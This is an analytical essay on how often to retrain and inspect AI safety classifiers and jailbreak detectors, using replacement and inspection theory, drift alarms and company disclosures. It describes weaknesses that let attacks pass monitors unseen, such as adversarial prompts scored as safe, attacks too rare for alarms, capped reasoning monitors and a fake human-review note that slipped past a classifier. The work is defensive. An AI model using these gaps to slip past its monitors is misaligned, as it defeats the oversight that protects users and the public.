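Retraining can help even when the data haven't drifted, because the model has more examples to learn from. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* that if the distribution stays the same, retraining after 1, 2, 4, 8 examples and so on leads to at most twice the total error of retraining after every example. For a million examples, that means about 20 retrainings, and under some common patterns of learning, four or five are nearly as good. The gaps between retrainings grow over time, whereas a pump that wears out needs replacing at regular intervals.

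Sima and colleagues extend their results to data that shift suddenly or drift slowly. They also prove that, without prior knowledge of the environment, no single rule comes close to the best schedule in every environment. A company therefore cannot avoid the first assumption by choosing a better algorithm. It needs at least rough knowledge of how its model gets worse.

A fixed retraining schedule can work well even when knowledge is rough. In Dasari's experiments on models that stay frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat both kinds of alarm when the drift was sudden or gradual. On network traffic that included intrusions, accuracy after the drift averaged 84% with a fixed schedule, 76% with an alarm triggered by a high error rate, and 71% with ADWIN. Without retraining, it fell to 29%. The alarms had immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right, which is seldom available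 in practice. However, the interval must be long enough to train and install a model. If that work takes even slightly longer, every second retraining has to be skipped.

### A jailbreak detector left alone for nine months

None of those experiments used a jailbreak detector. The best record for one comes from Piet and colleagues, who assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model as a detector on the first month's data, then tested it on the following months without changing it. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

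Retraining prevented nearly all of this. A detector retrained every week on correctly labelled prompts missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the one that was not retrained.

These attackers were not trying to beat the detector, so this is drift rather than adversarial deterioration. The attacks are also old, and all are single messages written by people, mostly role-play scripts. The researchers left out attacks spread over several messages and attacks found by automated search. In October 2026, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still cited this work as its evidence that detectors can degrade substantially over time.

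Part of the record is simulated, because nobody outside the AI companies has a log of every jailbreak tried on a given day in 2023. Piet and colleagues instead used votes from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random. They weighted half the draws, on average, toward those with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest toward those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest tricks. These draws produced 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks from only 74 different scripts, each paired with many harmful questions. The other 900 came from forums and similar sites. The rise to 5.5% therefore depends partly on how well votes reflect use.

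### Turning the decay into an interval

The false negative rate rose by 5.3 percentage points in nine months, an average of about 0.59 points a month. If the rise was steady, we can use the square-root rule to calculate a retraining interval from that rate.

The rule also needs prices, and those used here are invented round figures. Suppose a company faces 10,000 jailbreak attempts a month and pays $20,000 for each retraining. Each month of ageing then adds about 59 missed attacks to the monthly total. At $100 per miss, the monthly loss from staleness grows by about $5,900 each month. The best retraining interval is √(2 × 20,000 / 5,900), or about 2.6 months.

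| Price of a miss | Best interval | False negative rate just before retraining | Cost of retraining and staleness per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 8.2 months | 5.1% | $4,900 |
| $100 | 2.6 months | 1.7% | $15,300 |
| $1,000 | 25 days | 0.7% | $48,500 |

A hundredfold change in the price of a miss changes the interval only tenfold, so a company that knows the price within a factor of two can still set the interval roughly. But across the prices in the table, the interval ranges from less than a month to most of a year. The measured decay is the same in every row, so even a company that knew exactly how its classifier deteriorates could not set the interval without putting a price on a miss, and whether anyone can do that is a separate problem.

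The cost of a retraining matters just as much, and $20,000 may be far too high. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated system for updating a safety classifier at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time and at least six hours of training on eight high-end processors. The same job used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand. If a retraining cost $2,000, every interval in the table would be about a third as long, and a company that priced a miss at $100 should retrain every 25 days.

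### How far to trust the straight line

The calculation uses only the false negative rates at the start and end of the nine months. A steady rise from 0.2% to 5.5% would average about 2.9%, but the detector that the researchers did not retrain missed 4.2% of attacks over the whole period. This suggests that the rate rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The evidence is weak, because the 4.2% has a margin of error of two percentage points either way.

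If the false negative rate does level off, the company that prices a miss at $10 may do best never to retrain. A fresh detector saves money only while it is better than a fully stale one. Suppose the rate never goes above 5.5%. If it climbs steadily to that level, one retraining saves about $24,000 in total, slightly more than the $20,000 it costs. If it climbs faster early on, as the 4.2% average implies, one retraining saves about $12,000, and the company should never retrain. The same nine months of data are therefore consistent with both retraining every eight months and never retraining.

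If each miss costs $100, the savings are ten times as large, and retraining is worth its cost either way. The curve then shortens the best interval only a little. If the false negative rate initially rose by one percentage point a month, the best interval would be two months, and a company that kept retraining every 2.6 months would pay less than 4% extra.

A straight line also leaves out sudden jumps. Piet and colleagues averaged their false negative rates over 28 days, which smooths out any jump in misses caused by a single new jailbreak. Their continually retrained detector caught 9% of one kind of computer-generated attack and 12% of another, both absent from its training data. In the invented example, suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly attempts switched to attacks like these. The detector would miss about 450 of them, adding nearly as much loss as nine months of drift had. At $100 each,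 those misses would cost $45,000 a month, and a retraining that stopped them would pay for itself in two weeks.

Sangfor's experience suggests jumps are common. From April to June 2026, the company had to add 15 new kinds of threat to its classifier, about one every four days. Some were new jailbreak techniques, and others were ordinary-looking requests on subjects the classifier had never learned to block. On one of these subjects, false claims about territorial sovereignty, the classifier scored 22 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. Ming and colleagues report that it scored 99 after an update.

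The square-root rule can still hold when losses come in jumps. If new attacks arrive at random, and each adds a similar loss until the next retraining, the expected loss still grows in a straight line. A company that cannot see the jumps can do no better than retrain at the interval the rule gives, but one that sees each jump as it happens should ignore the calendar and retrain after the attack appears.

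The straight line also describes only the first version of the detector, which was trained on one month of data. Later versions were trained on all the data collected up to that point, and they seem to have decayed more slowly. In one set of runs, with correct labels and a threshold that flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 0.4% when retrained every two months. That difference implies a decay of roughly 0.2 points a month instead of 0.59. At $100 a miss, the best interval would then be over four months instead of 2.6. This estimate is crude, since the researchers did each run only once and rounding alone could change it by half, but it agrees with Sima and colleagues' finding that retrainings can be spaced further apart as data accumulate.

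Other security classifiers have lost accuracy faster. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. Detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but got worse rapidly on data from one or two years later, so yearly retraining brought only brief improvements. The comparison used training sets of a standard size for each year, which may be why the later detectors did not stay accurate for longer.

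### When the detector labels its own training data

Retraining needs new labelled examples, and paying people to label every prompt is too expensive. Piet and colleagues had people label only the first batch of data. Each week after that, the current version of the detector labelled that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers trained the next version on all the prompts labelled so far.

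With a full month of human labels to start from, retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as using correct labels throughout. In the last month of the record, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, and one retrained monthly had the same results. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each version could still recognise most of the new ones, and the next version learned from them.

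When people had labelled only the first week's data, the interval mattered a lot. The table shows the false negative rates that Piet and colleagues measured with the threshold set to flag 0.3% of harmless prompts. The monthly costs use the earlier invented figures, with a miss priced at $100, and exclude the cost of human labelling.

| Retraining | Correct labels: missed | Correct labels: cost | Own labels: missed | Own labels: cost |
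|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.2% | $89,000 | 2.7% | $114,000 |
| Monthly | 0.2% | $22,000 | 4.4% | $64,000 |
| Every two months | 0.4% | $14,000 | 4.5% | $55,000 |
| Never | 4.5% | $45,000 | 4.5% | $45,000 |

When the detector is retrained on correct labels, the costs are much as replacement theory predicts, and the cheapest of the four options lies between the extremes. But retraining every two months on the detector's own labels was no better than leaving it alone, so the company would pay $10,000 a month for no benefit.

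The square-root rule badly underestimates the harm from waiting. At a decay of 0.59 points a month, it predicts that moving from weekly to monthly retraining will add about 23 missed attacks a month. When the detector was retrained on its own labels, the move added 170. The formula counts only the attacks that get through before the next retraining, and assumes that retraining removes all the effects of the delay. But a stale detector labels some of the attacks it misses as harmless, and the next version learns from those labels, so a long wait makes that version worse too.

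With the self-labelled rates in the table, the cheapest choice is therefore never to retrain if a miss costs less than about $480, and to retrain weekly if it costs more. Neither of the longer intervals is cheapest, whatever a miss costs. A pump owner who is unsure of the costs can choose an intermediate interval and lose little, but an operator who does the same with a classifier can pay for retraining and still bear nearly all the losses of a stale one.

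Cheaper methods of retraining had the same problem. Piet and colleagues started a detector with a month of human labels, then retrained it each week on only the half of the data it classified with the least confidence. It caught 97.8% of jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 99.8% when they used all the data and 98.0% when they never retrained it. They also tried retraining only the model's final layer, which takes less computing. This version caught 99.9% with correct labels but 95.6% with its own labels, slightly less than the 96.4% it caught without retraining.

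## Whether the decay can be seen in time

Piet and colleagues could plot their detector's rising false negative rate because they knew which of their prompts were jailbreaks. A company doesn't know that about its own traffic. Its logs show the attacks the classifier flagged, but the attacks it missed are mixed in with harmless conversations. This casts doubt on the second assumption, visible condition.

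### Failures that nobody reports

A hidden failure goes unnoticed until someone inspects the equipment or needs it. A hospital's standby generator, for example, can seize up in March without anyone knowing until the power goes out in June. Attacks that a classifier misses stay hidden partly because an attacker who gets a forbidden answer has good reason to keep quiet, whereas a biologist whose harmless question is blocked may complain.

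Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal unless somebody supplies the true labels. Those labels typically don't arrive in real time, so a periodic test may find the problem only after days or weeks. Until then the company cannot apply a control limit, because it has no measurement of wear to compare with it.

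For equipment like the generator, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan set out the basic inspection model in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963). Each inspection costs c_i, and a hidden failure costs c_u per unit of time until the next inspection finds it. If failures arrive at a constant hazard λ, the best inspections are evenly spaced, and the interval x between them solves

e^(λx) − λx − 1 = λc_i / c_u.

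When failures are rare, the solution is close to x = √(2c_i / (λc_u)). This has the same square-root form as the rule for the boiler because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two inspections, so the average loss from a failure grows in proportion to the interval.

Suppose a new bypass starts to circulate about once every ten months, an inspection costs $5,000, and an undetected bypass costs $100,000 a month. The best interval between inspections is then almost exactly one month. The company spends $5,000 a month on inspections and loses about $5,000 a month to bypasses, each of which lasts about two weeks before an inspection finds it. Inspecting every two months would raise the total from about $10,000 a month to about $12,500. This calculation requires a rough value of λ, the rate at which new bypasses appear, but minimax versions of the model don't.

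Testing a generator shows whether it starts, but inspecting a classifier can miss a bypass. If each inspection has a 50% chance of finding the bypass, it goes undetected for an average of one and a half inspection intervals, compared with half an interval if inspections always find it. In the example, this shortens the best interval to about 18 days and raises the monthly cost to about $17,300.

That calculation assumes that each inspection is a fresh chance to find the bypass. If a company runs the same test set every month and nothing in it resembles the new attack, the company will miss the attack no matter how often it inspects.

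### Eleven months with the classifiers off

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a hidden failure that a simple inspection could have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological misuse did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. On those platforms, people working for outside vendors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

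A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The number of flags from these platforms would have been zero, as it would be if all the traffic were harmless. Telling these cases apart required sending a prompt that the classifiers ought to block and checking whether they blocked it. A weekly test would have exposed the gap within seven days, after roughly 3 million exchanges.

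Anthropic could still inspect the period afterwards because it had kept the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5, one of its models, checked every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the models' defences. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal Sonnet 5's false alarms but not the attacks it missed, so this inspection had its own false negative rate.

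The classifiers on these platforms failed because no traffic reached them, not because they had worn out, so monthly retraining would have made no difference. Anthropic published a risk assessment in February 2026, while the gap was open, without considering these platforms. It has since raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and written that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

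Leong found another way a monitor can fail unnoticed. A reasoning model generates hidden reasoning before it answers, and an operator who uses one as a monitor may cap the length of its output to save money. If the reasoning uses up the cap, the model returns an empty answer, and the software may record a default score. With a cap of 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google returned no valid scores on 100 prompts.

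Testing such a monitor on harmless prompts can give false reassurance. OpenAI's o3 returned valid scores for half of the simple harmless prompts at a cap of 46 tokens, but needed a cap of 117 for half of the harmful prompts disguised with added text. A cap of 80 would work for most of the harmless prompts but fail for most of the attacks. The attacks were also longer, and Leong did not test whether length alone explains the difference.

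### How a drift alarm works

Inspecting costs money each time, so it would be useful to have an alarm that runs continuously and needs no labels. The simplest kind watches the classifier's scores. In Leong's version it works in four steps:

1. The operator collects a reference sample, such as the scores of 100 ordinary prompts, and keeps it fixed.
2. The alarm keeps a sliding window of the 100 most recent scores. Each new score pushes out the oldest.
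3. After each prompt, the alarm computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a measure of the distance between two samples. For every possible score s, it compares the share of the reference sample at or below s with the share of the window at or below s. The statistic is the largest gap between these two shares.
4. The alarm fires if the statistic passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Leong ran the alarm on 50 streams of ordinary prompts, noted the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile.

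For example, if 90 of the 100 reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 58 of the latest 100 are, the gap at that point is 0.32. This gap would have set off the alarm in one of Leong's tests, where the threshold was 0.292. A larger reference sample makes the alarm more sensitive because it reduces chance differences. With 500 reference scores, the threshold fell to 0.187, and the alarm detected a shift affecting 30% of prompts in ten out of ten test streams, up from four.

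The statistic can't reliably detect an attack that makes up a small share of prompts. If attacks make up 1% of the window and the other 99% of prompts score as they always have, the attacks can raise the statistic by at most 0.01, however strange their scores are. Chance alone moves it by much more. In Leong's simulations, the alarm detected the change in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the prompts came from the shifted group. Cunningham and colleagues' system marked only 0.05% of real exchanges for refusal, so a new attack could be a serious problem for a company long before it reached 20% of prompts.

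### Faster alarms and false alarms

Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. The aim is to notice a change as soon as possible after it happens while keeping false alarms rare. The standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), dates from 1954. It adds up small deviations that a sliding window would forget:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the latest score, μ is the usual average and k is a small allowance that makes the total, S, drift back to zero when nothing has changed. The alarm fires when S passes a threshold. Suppose scores usually average 0.10, the allowance is 0.05 and the threshold is 2. If the average rises to 0.25, S grows by 0.10 per prompt and the alarm fires after about 20 prompts. Doubling the threshold to 4 doubles the delay to about 40 prompts but makes false alarms far rarer, because a much longer run of high scores would have to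 occur by chance.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, CUSUM comes close to the shortest worst-case delay that any method can achieve. If the operator knows the distributions before and after the change and accepts one false alarm every γ inputs, that delay is about

ln γ / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution differs from the old one. If D is 0.05, accepting one false alarm every 10,000 inputs gives a delay of about 184 inputs. Accepting only one every million gives about 276. False alarms become a hundred times rarer for a 50% longer delay, which is a good bargain.

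A small D is much harder to overcome. When attacks score much like harmless prompts, D shrinks roughly with the square of the attacks' share of traffic. An attack that is half as common therefore takes about four times as long to detect, and about twice as many attempts get through first. Leong's simulations show a similar pattern. CUSUM detected a shift affecting 12% of inputs after 88 inputs, about 11 of them shifted. It detected a shift affecting 4% after 931 inputs, about 37 of them shifted.

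CUSUM still did much better than the sliding window, which detected the 12% shift in only 55% of runs and took 1,421 inputs to do so. But Leong drew the simulated scores from a bell curve and started each alarm exactly when the shift began. On more varied harmless traffic, CUSUM gave false alarms almost every time in one run of an experiment and 6.6% of the time in another, nominally identical run. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

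### What set off the alarm in 800 runs

Leong's main experiment tested the sliding-window alarm on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are about a hundred times larger. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections: reworded harmful requests, requests in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), harmful passages placed in long texts, public jailbreaks, and harmful requests with computer-generated text added to fool a classifier. Each pairing of classifier and collection had 20 random repetitions at each of two window sizes, for 800 runs in total.

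The alarm succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it fired after the shift began and did not fire on a separate stream with no shift. It fired on the shifted stream in every run, but in the other 106 runs it fired too early, on the unshifted stream, or both. With a window of 100, the average delay in successful runs was 39.7 prompts.

The best classifier to watch depended on the shift. The alarm detected reworded requests after an average of 28 prompts when it used DeBERTa's scores and 70 when it used Llama Guard's. It detected the computer-generated additions after an average of 37 prompts with DeBERTa's scores and 28 with Llama Guard's.

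These delays are short, but they measure how quickly the alarm detects a change in scores, which Leong explicitly distinguishes from a loss of accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would trigger the alarm.

An attack that fools the classifier has the opposite effect. Leong tested all four classifiers on 22 harmful prompts that a computer search had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless prompts. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, and the alarm on its scores fired in 14 of 40 runs. With only 22 attacks, even the change in Llama Guard's scores was close to the limit of what the alarm could detect.

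The alarm can also fire because harmless users are doing something new. Leong calibrated it for DeBERTa on one collection of prompts, then ran it on harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%. A company would therefore have to recalibrate whenever its harmless traffic changed, for instance after launching a product for novelists. If attacks had already entered the new reference sample, they would be counted as normal.

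Even the lower false-alarm rates are a problem for a large service. In the main experiment, between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unshifted 500-prompt streams set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service that receives a million prompts a day would get about 40 to 190 false alarms daily. It could raise the threshold, but attacks would then have to make up an even larger share of the prompts before the alarm fired.

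Comparing two classifiers prompt by prompt avoids some of these problems, because a rare attack can be detected even if it doesn't change the average. Leong tested this on 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe. Llama Guard disagreed strongly enough to expose 37 of them, and Text-Moderation exposed 46. Leong set the threshold for strong disagreement so that 5% of clean prompts would also exceed it, which would mean 50,000 false alarms in a million harmless prompts. The comparison also works less well if the attacker can search for alterations that fool both classifiers. In a separate test on two versions of one model, such a search fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

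### Looking for the missed attacks

A classifier's scores are poor evidence about the attacks that fool it, so several other methods test what an attack achieves. Piet and colleagues built one called active monitoring. It separates a suspicious prompt into the exploit and the harmful question, then attaches the exploit to several other questions known to be harmful. It sends each combination to a language model and checks whether the answers are harmful. If the exploit gets the model to answer unrelated harmful questions, it is probably a universal jailbreak, even if no one has seen it before.

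With both methods set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the detector that retrained on its own labels missed 0.2%. But active monitoring did better on the computer-generated attacks that the self-trained detector had mostly missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms to label training data automatically. At a 1% false-alarm rate, analysts would get 10,000 false leads from every million harmless prompts. The method also works much better for universal jailbreaks than for narrow ones, which may work for only one question.

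A company can also estimate how its classifier will handle unfamiliar attacks before any arrive. The usual test sets aside part of each dataset and trains the classifier on the rest, so the classifier has already seen attacks from the same source. *When Benchmarks Lie* instead used 18 datasets of attacks and harmful requests, testing the classifier on each dataset after training it on the others. The usual test overstated performance by 8.4 percentage points on AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. For individual datasets, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1% to 25%.

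Part of the explanation is that 28% of the features the classifiers relied on most were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. For example, a classifier might learn to recognize attacks in one dataset by their formatting, then lose that clue when attacks come from elsewhere. Leaving out whole datasets gives a company a better idea of how much accuracy its classifier could lose when a new kind of attack appears. But it cannot show when that will happen, and the left-out datasets still contain only attacks that somebody has already collected.

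People who search for new attacks can find ones missing from those collections. Anthropic runs a programme for security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have also attacked its defences and found universal jailbreaks tailored to them. Anthropic used the results to improve its filters where they had missed attacks.

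Who inspects can matter more than how often. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from Anthropic's August disclosures that the UK institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Suppose one team has an 80% chance of finding a given bypass in a monthly inspection and another has a 20% chance. The average bypass would last about three weeks under the first team and four and a half months under the second. Anthropic aims to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined.

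Testers find bypasses that attackers could use. Threat investigators instead look for people who are already misusing the model, so their evidence comes from real attackers but arrives only after the misuse has started. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

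Investigators also need records that go back far enough. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because each request in a long campaign can look harmless on its own. It had caught several attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests. But if a classifier had been off for eleven months, 30 days of data would let investigators check only the last month.

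Reading only a sample of the records saves money but makes rare events easy to miss. Anthropic's monitor for misbehaviour by its own AI systems reads 0.2% of one category of internal traffic, and ai.rud.is notes that the cybersecurity incidents behind its higher risk rating all happened in that category. If a problem produces 50 exchanges and the monitor samples 0.2% at random, it has about a 10% chance of reading at least one of them.

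If a company measures wear by the number of bypasses found each month, the result will also depend on how hard people look. If ten testers find two bypasses in March and forty equally skilled testers find eight in April, the classifier may not have changed. The count becomes more informative if the company pays for the same number of hours from similarly skilled testers every month, but it will still rise if the testers get better at their work.

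## How deployed classifiers are updated, and whether an update restores them

Once testers or investigators find a bypass, the company has to decide how to fix it and how soon. Replacing a worn bearing in a pump makes the pump run as well as it ever did. The third assumption, restoration by retraining, is that retraining does the same for a classifier. Anthropic has published enough about its updates to test this assumption, and whether it holds depends on what was wrong with the classifier.

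### What prompts an update

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the classifiers the company introduced that May to prevent help with weapons of mass destruction. The company's response to a jailbreak depends on whether the jailbreak is publicly known, how well and how widely it works, what resources a fix would take, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. A replacement planner would recognise these considerations, because publicity and effectiveness determine the harm from keeping the old classifier, while resources and the effect on users determine the burden of changing it. But Anthropic attached no amounts or weights to them, and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) repeats them without a formula.

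Anthropic's published practice includes neither a fixed schedule for retraining classifiers nor a rule based on cost. In 2025 Anthropic promised to reassess at least once a year whether its safeguards were sufficient, and in 2026 it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, but such a review can leave the classifier unchanged.

Most of the repairs that Anthropic has described began with a reported attack. The company paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025 and up to $45,000 by February 2026, when its bounty programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Government testers also supply attacks. In one that Anthropic described in September 2025, a false note that a human had already reviewed the material was enough to get it past an early classifier. Anthropic patched the weakness. OpenAI has also fixed attacks reported by outsiders. In his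 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described finding and reporting attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then working with OpenAI on the fixes.

Anthropic also planned to run more powerful classifiers over stored conversations, where speed matters less, to find jailbreaks in use and perhaps estimate how often new ones appeared. This would come closer to measuring wear. By February 2026, Anthropic had given the work lower priority because it had not proved "actionable enough to prioritize".

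Some updates are unrelated to missed attacks. Anthropic has repeatedly altered its classifiers to make them cheaper to run, and it spent several weeks on the August 2026 biology retraining to reduce false positives. A new main model can also force an update. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built uses weights learned for one main model, which will not generally suit the next. A company that has to train a new probe anyway can make other fixes at the same time, much as engineers visiting a wind park to repair a broken turbine can service a worn one next to it. The timing of those fixes then depends on when the company releases new models.

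A company can change some classifiers without retraining them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy along with each piece of content and decides whether the content breaks it. If the policy omits a dangerous chemical, the company can add a sentence about it at almost no cost. But the new sentence helps only if the classifier can recognise what the sentence describes, and an attacker who hides the chemical's name in a riddle may still get through.

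### How long an update takes

In May 2025, Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days longer. It estimated that adjusting its classifiers could often fix a vulnerability within one to ten days. An attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might require a new defence technique or a different architecture, which would take weeks to months.

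Training and evaluation together take less than three hours, or about 1% of a ten-day response, so faster training would hardly shorten it. The rest of the time presumably goes to working out how the attack succeeds, producing examples of it, and installing the new version safely.

By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found by its bounty programme and outside testers, but it wrote that the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It left the estimate of one to ten days out of its new description of rapid response and promised to return to the subject in its next risk report. Thezvi found that the discussion of classifiers in that report, published in August, mostly repeated earlier ones.

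Inspecting more often can't make up for slow repairs. In the inspection example in the previous section, a new bypass appeared about every ten months and cost $100,000 a month until an inspection found it. With monthly inspections, the inspections and undetected bypasses together cost about $10,000 a month. If each repair takes ten days, every bypass does another $33,000 of damage, which adds about $3,300 a month. If each repair takes six weeks, it adds about $14,000 a month, more than the original total. The company pays for repair delays however often it inspects, so the best inspection interval hardly changes.

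### Nineteen days without Fable 5

US export controls of June 12, 2026 barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It also suspended Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small group of approved organisations could use.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back on July 1, 19 days after losing it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) described the new safeguards as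 approved by the US. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

A replacement rule that counted only the harm from missed attacks would probably have kept the old classifier. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were representative, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, so the staleness loss was close to zero. The new classifier also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic still had a good reason to install it, because its most capable public model was unavailable.

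A planner could try to include such a shutdown in the cost of a failure, c_f. If Fable 5 earned $5 million a day, an invented figure, 19 days offline would cost $95 million. But the planner also needs the chance that a given bypass will lead to a shutdown, which can be estimated only very roughly from a single case. That chance depends on what officials hear and how they interpret it, so it can change even if the classifier doesn't.

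After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Staff can raise the rating, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company plans to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. The scale helps put urgent repairs first, but it can't show whether a minor jailbreak is worth fixing, because it leaves out what the fix would cost and how many harmless requests the fix would block.

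### Repairs that leave some wear behind

Repairs do not always make a machine as good as new. Brown and Proschan set out the best-known model of this in *Imperfect Repair* (1983). In their model, a repair makes a failed machine as good as new with probability p. Otherwise the repair is minimal, meaning that the machine runs again but is as likely to fail as it was just before it broke. Replacing a burst hose on an old engine, for example, is a minimal repair.

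Under this model, the hazard of needing a full restoration is p times the ordinary hazard. The machine in the earlier example wears steadily and lasts 10.6 months on average. If only one repair in four fully restores it, full restorations come about 21.3 months apart, with an average of four failures in each period. The machine therefore breaks down every 5.3 months on average, twice as often as if every repair were perfect.

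A classifier update can also be a minimal repair. If it blocks only the prompt a tester reported and doesn't fix the underlying weakness, the next attacker is about as likely to succeed as before.

Kijima (1989), in *Some Results for Repairable Systems with General Repair*, allowed repairs to be partly successful. He gave each machine a virtual age, the age of an unrepaired machine in the same condition, and described two ways a repair might reduce it. Suppose a mechanic services a machine once a year and every service is half effective. If each service removes half of all the wear, the machine's virtual age just after servicing is 0.5 years, then 0.75, then 0.875, and never exceeds one year. If each service removes only half of the wear added since the last one, the virtual age just after servicing is 0.5 years, then 1, then 1.5, and keeps rising.

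These possibilities lead to different retraining policies. Suppose first that each retraining leaves behind a share b of the whole staleness loss, which grows by a per month between retrainings. Over many cycles of T months, with a retraining cost of K, the average cost per month is

K/T + (aT/2) × (1 + b)/(1 − b),

and the best interval is

T* = √(2K/a) × √((1 − b)/(1 + b)).

In the earlier invented example, a retraining cost $20,000 and the monthly loss grew by $5,900 each month. A company that could fully restore its classifier would retrain every 2.6 months, at a cost of $15,300 a month. If retraining removes only half of the loss, the best interval falls to 1.5 months and the cost rises to $26,600 a month. The interval is shorter because each retraining leaves half of the built-up loss in place, so waiting longer leaves more behind.

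If a retraining can remove only recent wear, whatever it misses stays for good. The loss just after each retraining then rises by an average of ba per month, however often the company retrains. If retraining is half effective, this permanent loss grows by $2,950 a month every month, and only a redesign can remove it. A company that pays $1 million for a redesign should then order one about every 26 months, according to the square-root rule. If retraining removes 95% of the recent wear, the company can wait almost seven years. Anthropic's division between quick adjustments and slower architectural changes resembles this version's division between routine services and overhauls.

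### What one retraining restored

Retraining a classifier requires examples of what went wrong, whereas a mechanic can replace a worn bearing without knowing how it wore out. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied how few examples are enough. They had a language model write many variations on an observed jailbreak, a technique they called jailbreak proliferation, and trained a classifier on the results. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of just over 15.

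Anthropic tried the same technique on about 16,000 prompts that people had written to attack one of its earlier classifier systems. It divided the prompts in two by date, trained a classifier on generated variations of the earlier attacks, and tested it on the later ones. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

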